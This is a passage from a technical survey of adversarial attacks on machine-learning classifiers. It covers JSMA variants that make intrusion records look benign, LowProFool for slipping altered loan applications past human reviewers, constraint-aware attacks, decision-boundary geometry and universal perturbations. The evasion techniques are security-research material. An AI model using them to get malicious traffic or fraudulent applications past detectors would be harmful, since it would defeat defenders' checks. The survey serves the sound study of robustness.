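Sheatsley and colleagues modified JSMA to keep a record's fields consistent with each other. Their version can raise or lower a feature, and it checks the record after selecting each one. It learns the rules from the training data, treating a feature as compatible with a protocol if the two occur together in at least one record. If the attack selects a feature that requires another protocol, it switches the protocol and sets the incompatible columns to zero. These changes count towards the L0 size.

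The rules leave far more freedom for TCP than for UDP or ICMP, a protocol for network messages such as error reports. In NSL-KDD, a standard collection of connection records, 112 columns are compatible with TCP, but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP.

The attack made more than 95% of the records it tried look benign on both NSL-KDD and the newer UNSW-NB15 dataset. Against one NSL-KDD detector, it changed an average of about four of the 123 columns and succeeded on at least 99% of the records in each attack class. But even before the attack, this detector labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious test records (39%) as benign, and the success rates cover only the remaining 3,884.

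In almost all the altered records, the attack changed the service to IRC, an internet chat system, and raised a count related to file access. Both properties are heavily skewed towards benign records in NSL-KDD. The attack may therefore exploit how this dataset was compiled, and the same changes might be less effective against a detector trained on other traffic.

The altered records obey the learned protocol rules but may still not correspond to possible traffic. For example, NSL-KDD includes the share of recent connections that went to the same service and the share that went to different services. Changing one affects the other, but a rule that links each column only to the protocol doesn't enforce this. The rules can also be too strict, because they forbid any valid combination missing from the training data.

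A possible record may also no longer describe a working attack. Sheatsley and colleagues say checking this would require a network similar to the one that produced the data, which is difficult for an old collection like NSL-KDD. Instead, they took 317 malicious records that the classifier had labeled confidently and froze random sets of features to represent those an attacker would have to preserve. The success rate began to fall when about 12 of the 41 original features remained free to change, and was just under 50% with five. This shows that the attack can succeed by changing many different combinations of features, but a random set of frozen features is a poor substitute for the set that makes a particular intrusion work.

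Later work has the same gap. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises several JSMA studies for leaving it unclear whether their altered traffic is valid. One study put altered packets back into the traffic flow but, according to the paper, did not adequately explain how the traffic would keep its function. The survey *SoK* (2023) is more favourable to the method itself, noting that JSMA's feature selection could be used to preserve the structure of a traffic flow.

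### Hiding changes from the person who reads the form

On a loan application, the attacker may also need to get past a human reader. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, assume that a bank's expert checks important columns such as income more carefully than the rest. Their attack, LowProFool, gives each column j a weight vⱼ for how closely the expert inspects it, then minimises:

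loss(x + r, t) + λ × ‖v ⊙ r‖₂

The operator ⊙ multiplies each change by its column's weight, and λ balances reaching the target class t against avoiding closely watched columns. Suppose an application needs 1 more point for approval. Income adds 4 points per unit and has a weight of 0.9, while a minor column adds 2 points per unit and has a weight of 0.1. Changing income alone takes 0.25 units, for a weighted size of 0.225. Changing the minor column alone takes a larger change of 0.5 units, but its weighted size is 0.05.

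LowProFool follows the gradient of this sum for a fixed number of steps and clips every column to the range found in the data. It then returns the record that fools the classifier with the smallest weighted change. LowProFool is closer to the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimised a weighted sum, than to DeepFool, because it doesn't calculate a step to the boundary. The benchmark *TabAttackBench* (2025) nevertheless describes it as an updated version of DeepFool.

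The paper has two mistakes that affect implementations of the attack. The formula for v divides by the squared length of the vector of correlations, but it should divide by the length to give the unit vector described in the text. The last line of the pseudocode measures the weighted size of the altered record when it should measure that of the perturbation.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on 250 records from each of four credit datasets. They used the strength of each column's correlation with the label as its weight:

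| Dataset | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | LowProFool L2 | DeepFool L2 | LowProFool weighted L2 | DeepFool weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

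LowProFool's perturbations were larger than DeepFool's on every dataset, but 20% to 60% smaller after weighting. The averages include only successful attempts, which slightly favors LowProFool because it failed more often. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 59% of records in one dataset, 19% in another and none in the other two.

LowProFool's advantage after weighting is unsurprising, since LowProFool, unlike DeepFool, minimises the weighted change. The experiment did not test whether experts would overlook the changes. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance to the nearest other record, so these changes may not be subtle.

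Attacks rank differently when subtlety is defined differently. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compares five attacks on five datasets using four measures. Overall, LowProFool did better than two fixed-budget attacks but worse than DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, partly because it made larger changes to columns whose values normally vary little. Even a modest change to such a column can look odd. LowProFool's weights don't prevent this, because a column that correlates weakly with the label can still have a narrow range.

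In LowProFool, Ballet and colleagues also avoided the hardest constraints by treating discrete columns as continuous and dropping unordered categories. Clipping keeps each value in range, but it doesn't ensure that counts are whole numbers or that two columns stay consistent with each other.

### How constraints change the success rate

Suppose an attack changes the classifier's decision on 90 of 100 records, but 72 of the altered records are impossible. Counting every changed decision gives a robust accuracy of 10%, which overstates the danger because it includes the impossible records. Counting only the 18 valid ones gives 82%, which overstates the safety because a second attack that searches only among valid records might succeed on 50, making the true figure at most 50%.

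Both errors can be large. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), up to 82% of the examples from PGD, a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps, broke rules learned from network and phishing data. Moving the examples back to valid values restored 34% of the model's accuracy in one domain. The paper concludes that constraints make classifiers inherently more robust, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that they did not.

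The difference may come partly from when the attack applies the rules. Repairing a finished example can undo the changes that fooled the classifier. The adapted JSMA repairs the record during the search, so it can then look for further changes. The restored accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who accounts for the rules.

*TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, similarly reports that ignoring constraints overstates robustness and leads to worse choices of model and defence. This overstatement would be expected if an evaluator discards invalid records and never runs an attack designed to produce valid ones. Counting invalid records as successes would make models look less robust.

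The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) first runs CAPGD, a gradient attack adapted to constraints, then uses a slower search on the records that CAPGD failed to change. An early version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), covers categorical columns, columns the attacker cannot change and relationships between columns, and reports tests on credit scoring, phishing and botnet detection.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) compares CAA with CAPGD alone and with two search attacks, BF* and MOEVA. CAA reduced accuracy by up to 96.1% compared with CAPGD, 84.3% compared with BF* and 21.7% compared with MOEVA, though typical differences may be much smaller. CAA was the strongest attack in all but one case, where BF* left accuracy 0.6 percentage points lower. It also ran up to five times faster than MOEVA and up to 418 times faster than BF*.

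In the worst case, even a gradient attack built to handle constraints missed nearly all the valid records that a further search found. These figures don't measure JSMA or DeepFool directly, but the older methods would probably miss many too, unless someone adapted them as Sheatsley and colleagues did.

### What an evaluator should record

A success rate on records has little meaning without the rules behind it. The three main studies set different rules, and all of them checked validity only on the features:

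| | Grosse and colleagues | Sheatsley and colleagues | Ballet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that may change | manifest features, at most 20 | columns compatible with the protocol | numerical columns |
| Direction | adding only | raising or lowering | raising or lowering, within the observed range |
| Links between features | avoided by restricting the choice | protocol rules learned from data | none enforced |
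| Where validity was checked | features only | features only | features only |

An evaluator should also state how many altered records broke a rule and whether these counted as successes, failures or neither. The evaluator should say where the rules came from, because rules written by an expert and rules learned from data can allow different records.

To check the real object, the evaluator first has to show that it exists and still works. For malware, this means showing in a controlled setting that a program with the altered features exists and behaves as before. For network traffic, it means showing that a real connection produces the altered record and still carries out the intrusion. The evaluator should then extract the features again and rerun the classifier on them, because building the object may have changed features that the attack did not change.

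## Measuring the shape of the decision boundary

A minimum-norm attack on one input measures the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary normal at the nearest point. In the three-class example, dividing DeepFool's perturbation (0.12, 0.16, 0) by its length of 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the unit normal to the boundary between A and B. On a neural network both measurements are approximate, because DeepFool's perturbation often ends past the boundary and points at an angle to the normal.

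Researchers can repeat the attack on many images to average the distances to the boundary, compare its normals, and measure how it curves around each point the attack reaches. Two perturbations of the same image also define a plane, and colouring each point by the classifier's decision gives an undistorted cross-section of the decision regions around the image.

### How the distance changes during training

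Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the distance to the decision boundary during training. Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs, with 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added noise and tried again.

Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after the first epoch and then fell, while the test error was still decreasing. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary, but misclassified images were much closer to it than correctly classified ones. When the team replaced half of each training batch with images from PGD, the repeated-gradient attack, the average distance fell much less, and on MNIST it rose slightly.

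Mickisch and colleagues argue that overfitting can't explain the fall in distance to the decision boundary, because test error fell at the same time. They also reject lack of capacity as an explanation, because the same network kept larger distances under adversarial training. The second argument is weaker, since a network may have enough capacity for high accuracy or large distances but not both.

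DeepFool's error probably did not cause the fall in measured distances. The paper describes the attack as working on the softmax output. With two classes and a logit lead of z, this makes the first distance estimate too large by a factor of sinh(z) ÷ z, which is 1.2 for a lead of 1 and 15 for a lead of 5. Networks usually become more confident during training, so this error would increase the measured distances.

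The short distances of misclassified images suggest that DeepFool could help choose which examples to label. In *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) ran DeepFool on unlabelled images and requested labels for those with the smallest perturbations. They added each labelled image and its perturbed copy to the training set with the same label, so each label provided two examples. Ranking the images needs no labels, but the closest images may resemble each other, in which case labelling all of them adds little.

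### Why random noise is much weaker

Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance D from the input, and that w is its normal, scaled to length 1. Moving a distance t in a direction v, also of length 1, changes the distance to the boundary by t × (w · v). If the input may move either way along v, it reaches the boundary after:

t = D ÷ |w · v|

When v equals w, this distance is D. For a random direction in d dimensions, the average of (w · v)² is 1/d, because the squares of v's d components add up to 1 and each has the same average. A typical value of |w · v| is therefore 1/√d, which gives:

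t ≈ √d × D

The boundary is about 55 times farther away in a random direction than in the nearest direction for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 features), and about 388 times farther for a 224 × 224 colour image (150,528 features). This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues could add much stronger random noise to digits and leave half of them correctly classified.

The distance to the decision boundary varies a lot between random directions. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation in half of all random directions would need to be more than 82 times as long as the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, but in one in twenty it would need to be less than 28 times as long. The median is a better summary than the mean, which is infinite because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

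An attacker may also be able to search for the best perturbation within a limited set of directions. If these form a random subspace of m dimensions, the part of w inside it has a length of about √(m/d), so the distance becomes:

t ≈ √(d/m) × D

A random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions contains an adversarial perturbation about ten times as long as the smallest one in the full space. On a large image, this perturbation can still be hard to see.

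Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved bounds around this estimate. For a linear classifier with ten classes and CIFAR-10 images, their formulas imply that the smallest perturbation that changes the decision within a random 250-dimensional subspace is, with at least 95% probability, 3.0 to 4.2 times as large as the smallest in any direction. The range is much wider for a single random direction.

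The law can fail when the boundary is curved, because a step in a random direction moves the input mostly sideways. If the boundary curves like a circle of radius R, then at a sideways distance s it lies about s² ÷ 2R from where a flat boundary would be. The input moves almost √d × D sideways before it reaches a flat boundary, so this gap is about d × D² ÷ 2R. The gap is small compared with D only if R is much larger than d × D ÷ 2. For a random subspace, d/m replaces d.

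The theorem for curved boundaries has a condition of the same form. For two classes and a 250-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10 images, the radius must be at least 79 times D for the bounds to hold with 80% probability. The paper fits the largest possible ball against each side of the boundary at each point, and defines the radius as that of the smallest such ball. A single sharp bend far from the input can therefore violate the condition. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where no ball fits on one side, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

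Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless report that the estimate closely matched their measurements on several image networks. One likely reason is that the boundary's average curvature is the main curvature effect along random directions. If only ten of 3,071 directions along the boundary are strongly curved, most random directions have only a small component along those ten.

### How to compute curvature

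Let F be the logit of the original class minus the logit of a rival, so that the boundary between them is where F = 0. The gradient ∇F points along the normal, and the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of F, describes how the gradient changes. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is:

κ(v) = vᵀHv ÷ ‖∇F‖

The best-fitting circle has radius 1 ÷ |κ|. With this order of subtraction, κ is negative where the boundary bends around the input and positive where it bulges towards the input.

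In an earlier example, DeepFool moved from (0, 0) to (0, 1) for the score 1 − x2 − x1². The gradient at (0, 1) is (0, −1), and the only nonzero entry of the Hessian is −2, for x1. Along v = (1, 0), the curvature is −2 and the radius is 0.5. The boundary bends around the input with a radius smaller than the distance of 1, so some nearby boundary point must be closer to the input than (0, 1). Measuring curvature is therefore another way to check a reported minimum, and here it finds an error that the shrinking and angle tests miss.

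In d dimensions, the boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures, which describe how much it bends in d − 1 perpendicular directions. They are eigenvalues of the matrix:

PHP ÷ ‖∇F‖, where P = I − nnᵀ and n = ∇F ÷ ‖∇F‖

P removes each direction's component along the normal. The normal itself therefore adds an eigenvalue of zero, which the researcher should discard.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested earlier formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. They concluded that a formula equivalent to this one was incorrect, but the errors they reported are exactly what the extra zero would produce. A version in Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis has a more serious problem. It doesn't scale the gradient to length 1 before computing P. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the correct curvature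 is 0.1, its average error was about 150,000.

ReLU networks need a further adjustment. Their logits are linear between corners, so the Hessian is zero almost everywhere even if the boundary bends overall. One solution is to compare gradients a small distance h apart:

Hv ≈ (∇F(z + hv) − ∇F(z)) ÷ h

Here z is the boundary point. The result depends on h, which determines how many corners the comparison spans. Paiton and colleagues avoided having to choose h by training networks with ELUs, which replace the ReLU's sharp corner with a smooth curve.

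### Connected regions and mostly flat boundaries

Adversarial examples might lie in small pockets, cut off from the ordinary images of the class the network assigns to them. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such pockets by trying to connect pairs of images in the same class with a path that stays in that class. Their search starts with a straight line between the two images. If part of the line leaves the class, the search moves the midpoint to the nearest point inside the class, then repeats the procedure on each half.

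They tested CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 pairs of each of three types: two ordinary images, an ordinary image and a perturbed image from another class, and an ordinary image and perturbed random noise. In the last two types, they had perturbed the second image until the network gave it the same label as the first. The search found a path every time, and the paths were nearly straight.

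These results are good evidence against isolated pockets, but they don't prove that each class forms a single connected region, because the search checked only sampled points along each path and 3,000 successful pairs can't rule out rare exceptions. The regions are not convex. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not.

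The team then measured the curvature of the LeNet and Network in Network decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and only a few directions were strongly curved. The printed formula for P has the same scaling error as the one in the thesis, so the exact values are reliable only if the code scaled the gradient correctly.

To see whether images share the curved directions, the team collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted the directions that best summarised them. Near unseen images, the boundary curved much more along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Many of the shared directions looked like small striped patterns, similar to the edge detectors that image networks often learn.

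The first 200 shared directions cover 6.5% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the share of a vector's length that remains after projecting it onto them:

| Direction | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smallest perturbation found | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The random value is as expected, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. The perturbations lie much more in the shared directions than chance would predict, and noise confined to those directions changed more decisions than noise perpendicular to them. The shared directions are therefore an important part of the network's vulnerability, but they account for only about 36% to 41% of a typical perturbation's squared length.

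The paper also uses curvature to detect perturbed images. An image just across the boundary has the same nearest boundary as the original, but the order of subtraction in F is reversed, so the average curvature changes sign. This reasoning makes sense for very small perturbations, but an attacker who moves farther into the wrong class may reach a place where the nearest boundary has a different shape.

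### Using flatness to attack with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the classifier's decisions cannot compute a gradient, but can estimate the normal of a nearly flat boundary from them. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into an attack called GeoDA:

1. Find any image that the classifier puts in another class. Use binary search on the line between it and the original to find a boundary point.
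2. Add different samples of random noise to the boundary point and record each decision.
3. Reverse the sign of every noise sample that leaves the image in its original class. Average all the samples to estimate the normal.
4. Starting from the original image, move in the estimated direction until the decision changes, which gives a new boundary point.
5. Return to step 2, using more noise samples each time.

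The average works because noise that crosses a flat boundary tends to point along the normal, while its other components are equally likely to be positive or negative and gradually cancel out. With N samples of standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is about:

0.80 ÷ √(0.64 + d/N)

For a 224 × 224 colour image and 10,000 queries, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is 0.20. Moving along the estimated normal would reach a flat boundary at about five times the minimum distance, compared with about 388 times for a typical random direction. GeoDA can also restrict the noise to smooth, low-frequency patterns. With 5,000 such patterns, the same number of queries would give a cosine of 0.75 if the true normal were made up entirely of those patterns. In practice only part of it is, which limits the gain.

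Rahmati and colleagues prove that the attack converges to the smallest L2 perturbation if the boundary's curvature is bounded. Where the boundary curves sharply, more of the noise falls on one side, so the average is a less accurate estimate of the normal.

Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it can also find nearby boundaries that gradient masking hides from DeepFool.

### Many short directions around one image

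The square-root law describes random subspaces. Paiton and colleagues instead searched for subspaces in which the boundary is as close as possible. For each image, they found a short perturbation that changed the decision, then the shortest one they could find perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50.

They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, on a ResNet-50 and a much larger wide residual network. They used two copies of each network, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Within each subspace, they also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions.

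Their accuracy figures for the ResNet-50 show how many of the 100 images reach the boundary within a given L2 distance, using either the first direction or the tenth:

| Distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
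| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, an attacker who couldn't use the nine shortest directions would still find a perturbation of at most 0.25 for 89 images. The distance grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. This agrees with the 2017 evidence against isolated pockets. The boundary also usually stayed close between the 50 directions, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

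The result is consistent with the square-root law. For a random 50-dimensional subspace of the CIFAR-10 input space, the law predicts that the smallest perturbation that changes the decision is about eight times the overall minimum, but these subspaces were chosen because the boundary is close within them. Fifty directions are also only 1.6% of the total, so the boundary can still be flat in most directions.

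Each CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes. Even if the boundaries with all nine were flat and equally close to the image, 50 mutually perpendicular directions could not all reach a boundary within 2.3 times the minimum distance. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away within a large subspace. If that holds for all 50 directions, the boundary must curve around the image.

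The distances between the 50 directions are probably too small, because the averages include only boundary points with valid pixel values. At least 40% of the sampled directions on the ordinary network and 60% on the adversarially trained one reached such a point. The problem is worse on MNIST, where about 90% of the sampled directions in six-dimensional subspaces left the valid range before reaching the boundary.

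The paper also identifies an error in earlier counts of perpendicular directions. Those studies clipped pixel values after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the second pixel is already black, clipping turns the second direction into (1, 0) and the angle shrinks to 45 degrees. In a check of two such methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping.

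### Curvature and vulnerability

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images. Paiton and colleagues measured this at the ends of ten directions for each of 50 images on ResNet-50. The boundary was more curved near images than at points between two test images. It was also more curved within the chosen subspaces than in random ones, and adversarial training flattened it most in the chosen subspaces. Training method made more difference than network design or test accuracy, but the comparison covers only two designs, and the curvature results for the larger network come from ten images.

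This link does not establish that curvature causes vulnerability, since adversarial training changes many things at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They trained networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, without adversarial examples, and reported robustness comparable to adversarial training. Reducing the curvature of the loss can therefore improve robustness, but this isn't the same as the curvature of the boundary, and the penalty may also have changed the size of the gradients.

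The direction of the bend is less certain than its size. The 2017 and 2026 studies both report that curvature near images is mostly negative on ordinary networks, but their formulas have opposite signs when the subtraction is done in the same order. A boundary that bends around the image would then have negative curvature under one formula and positive curvature under the other, so the matching signs don't show that the studies found the same shape.

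### Measuring the area of the boundary

Distance and curvature describe the boundary near one point. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) measures how much boundary there is in a whole region. This amount is the boundary's length in two dimensions and the equivalent of surface area in higher dimensions.

Their method counts random points close to the boundary. For a small ε, the volume of the region within ε of the boundary is about 2ε times the boundary's area. A straight boundary across a square with sides of length 1 has length 1, so about 2% of random points lie within 0.01 of it. A winding boundary twice as long would have about 4% of the points within that distance. For a neural network, the team sampled 100,000 points and counted those whose class changed under the fast gradient sign method with a very small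 ε.

They applied this to small networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, training ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. In convolutional networks, the area near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, but the area near boundary points between images of different classes generally increased with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the area near training images kept falling after accuracy had peaked.

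The abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too strong. The team also trained the convolutional networks for more epochs when the dropout rate was higher. Mickisch and colleagues had found that the boundary keeps moving during training, so some of the change in area may come from the longer training.

The fast gradient sign method is another source of error because it measures L-infinity distance, whereas the formula for the layer uses L2. For a flat boundary with normal w, the L2 distance is the L-infinity distance multiplied by ‖w‖₁ ÷ ‖w‖₂, which depends on how evenly w is spread across the features. If dropout changes that spread, the measured area can change even when the true area does not. The attack can also miss nearby boundaries, especially where the gradients are close to zero.

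Burfitt and colleagues did not test whether networks with a smaller boundary area are harder to attack. Such a network could still have its boundary close to every image, so measuring boundary area cannot replace running a minimum-norm attack.

### Why the boundary lies so close

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the short distances, and these measurements support some parts of them better than others.

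The mostly flat boundaries fit Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are locally linear, so many small changes to an input add up. But flatness alone doesn't determine how far a boundary is from an input. Adversarial training makes boundaries both flatter and more distant, so excessive linearity can't be the whole explanation.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also found the linear explanation incomplete. They start from the idea that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full input space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on this surface but cross it at a shallow angle. If the boundary is a distance L away along the surface and crosses it at an angle θ, the shortest distance through the full space is:

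D = L × sin θ

With L = 10 and an angle of one degree, D is only 0.17. The perturbation then points almost straight out of the surface, towards inputs unlike any natural image.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel also model the images as lying near a low-dimensional surface. They propose that training first brings the boundary close to the whole surface, then forms shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. The boundary stays close to the images because the network needs only small dimples to classify them correctly.

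Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the vulnerable directions contain useful information. A faint pattern may predict the correct class in both training and test images, so a network learns to use it even though an attacker can easily change it. To test this, they perturbed training images towards other classes, relabelled them as those classes, and trained a new network on them. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but the network classified ordinary test images far better than chance.

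All four explanations predict short distances, so DeepFool's distance measurements can't distinguish between them. The boundary's normals are more informative. In the 2017 study, adversarial perturbations had a much larger component in the shared curved directions than random vectors did, while differences between images had a smaller one. This fits both tilted and dimpled boundaries, since both predict perturbations that point away from the surface of natural images. A stronger test would compare each normal with an estimate of that surface, but the result would depend on how good the estimate is.

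Curvature could help distinguish a tilted decision boundary from a dimpled one. A tilted boundary can be flat between neighbouring images, while a dimpled one has to bend as it passes from one side of the image surface to the other. Paiton and colleagues found bending near images, which seems closer to the dimpled picture, but they measured it around individual images and didn't follow the boundary from one to the next. The training results are also mixed. The rise in distance after the first epoch could reflect dimples forming, but the dimple model does not obviously explain why the distance then falls.

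Boundary measurements alone can't show whether the vulnerable directions contain useful information, because the same boundary could arise from real patterns in the data or from accidents of training. Testing this requires labels, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Their explanation is compatible with boundary tilting, since a network might tilt the boundary because a faint pattern helps it predict the class.

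## Finding directions that fool a classifier on most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters the decision on most images, so the attacker computes it once and then only has to add it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such perturbations exist for ImageNet classifiers and can be small enough to be hard to see. They require a universal perturbation v to meet two conditions:

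‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the largest size allowed for v, the probability is over natural images x, and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes. It includes wrong predictions that become right, so it is not quite the same as an error rate.

### Building the perturbation image by image

The algorithm builds v from a set of sample images:

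1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding v already changes its class, skip it.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from x + v to find a short step Δv that takes the image out of its original class.
4. Replace v with v + Δv. If the result is larger than ξ, project it back to the nearest vector of the allowed size. Under L2 this means shrinking v to length ξ, and under L-infinity it means clipping each entry to between −ξ and ξ.
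5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. If it is below 1 − δ, go through the images again.

The projection can stop the perturbation from fooling inputs that it fooled before. In the three-class example, the inputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.7) both belong to class A. Ignoring the 2% overshoot, DeepFool moves the first to the boundary with B by adding (0.12, 0.16, 0). After the same change, the second is still in A and is 0.1 from C, so the algorithm adds (0, 0, 0.1). The total, (0.12, 0.16, 0.1), works for both inputs and has an L2 size of 0.224.

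If ξ is 0.21, the projection shrinks this vector to (0.113, 0.150, 0.094), which fools the classifier on neither input. Further passes end the same way, even though (0.12, 0.16, 0) is within the limit and would fool the classifier on one of the two inputs. The published pseudocode stops only when it reaches the target fooling rate, so with a target of 80% it would run forever. An implementation should cap the number of passes and return the best v it has found, which may not be the last.

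### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built perturbations for six networks from 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. On the 0–255 pixel scale, they set ξ to 2,000 for L2 and 10 for L-infinity, each about 4% of an average image's size. They also added each network's L-infinity perturbation to images for the other five networks:

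| Network | L2 fooling rate | L-infinity fooling rate | L-infinity perturbation on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

The rates on the 10,000 images used to build the perturbations were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so the perturbations work about as well on new images. A perturbation built for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled it on more than 30% of the validation images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a fooling rate of about 50% requires around 2,000 images.

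The perturbations transferred best between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Perturbations from either of these two fooled every other network on more than half of the images, so they would be the best choice for an attacker who doesn't know the target network. The comparison has no random-noise baseline at the same L-infinity limit, though. Random noise with an L2 size of 2,000 changed 10% of CaffeNet's decisions, and an L-infinity limit of 10 allows an L2 size of up to about 3,900, so some of the transfer may come from a general sensitivity to noise.

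Universal perturbations mostly changed images' labels to a few dominant ones, although the algorithm doesn't target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Later measurements on CIFAR-10 show that training affects which classes lie near an image. Paiton and colleagues found 50 short directions around each image that led to wrong classes. Adversarial training usually increased the number of different wrong classes these directions reached, and for eight of the ten original classes it spread the directions more evenly among the wrong classes.

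A network can have many universal perturbations. Shuffling the sample images produced different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the perturbations may still have had something in common. They also looked alike.

This variety of perturbations makes retraining less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. They then computed a new perturbation, which fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%, and more rounds didn't improve on the first.

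### Testing for shared boundary normals

If the boundary normals near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network. The team estimated that random noise needs an L2 size of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical ImageNet image, ten times the limit of 2,000 they set for the universal perturbation. By the square-root law from the previous section, the smallest perturbation that fools the network on a typical image has a size of about 50, so the universal perturbation was about 40 times larger.

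To look for shared structure, they ran DeepFool on every validation image, scaled each perturbation to length 1, and used these approximate normals to the decision boundary as the columns of a matrix N. The singular values of N measure how strongly the normals, taken together, lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few values are large and the rest are small, most normals lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

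In the three-class example, suppose B is the nearest class for three inputs in class A and C is nearest for a fourth. The matrix then has three columns equal to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one equal to (0, 0, 1). Its singular values are √3, 1 and 0, so the normals span only two of the three dimensions.

For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. The team then picked a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for a random vector from the full space and about 85% for the algorithm's perturbation.

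The sum of the separate perturbations for all the sample images was much less effective than a perturbation of the same size found by the algorithm. The algorithm does better because it updates v after each image and chooses the next step from the new v.

### What a flat boundary explains

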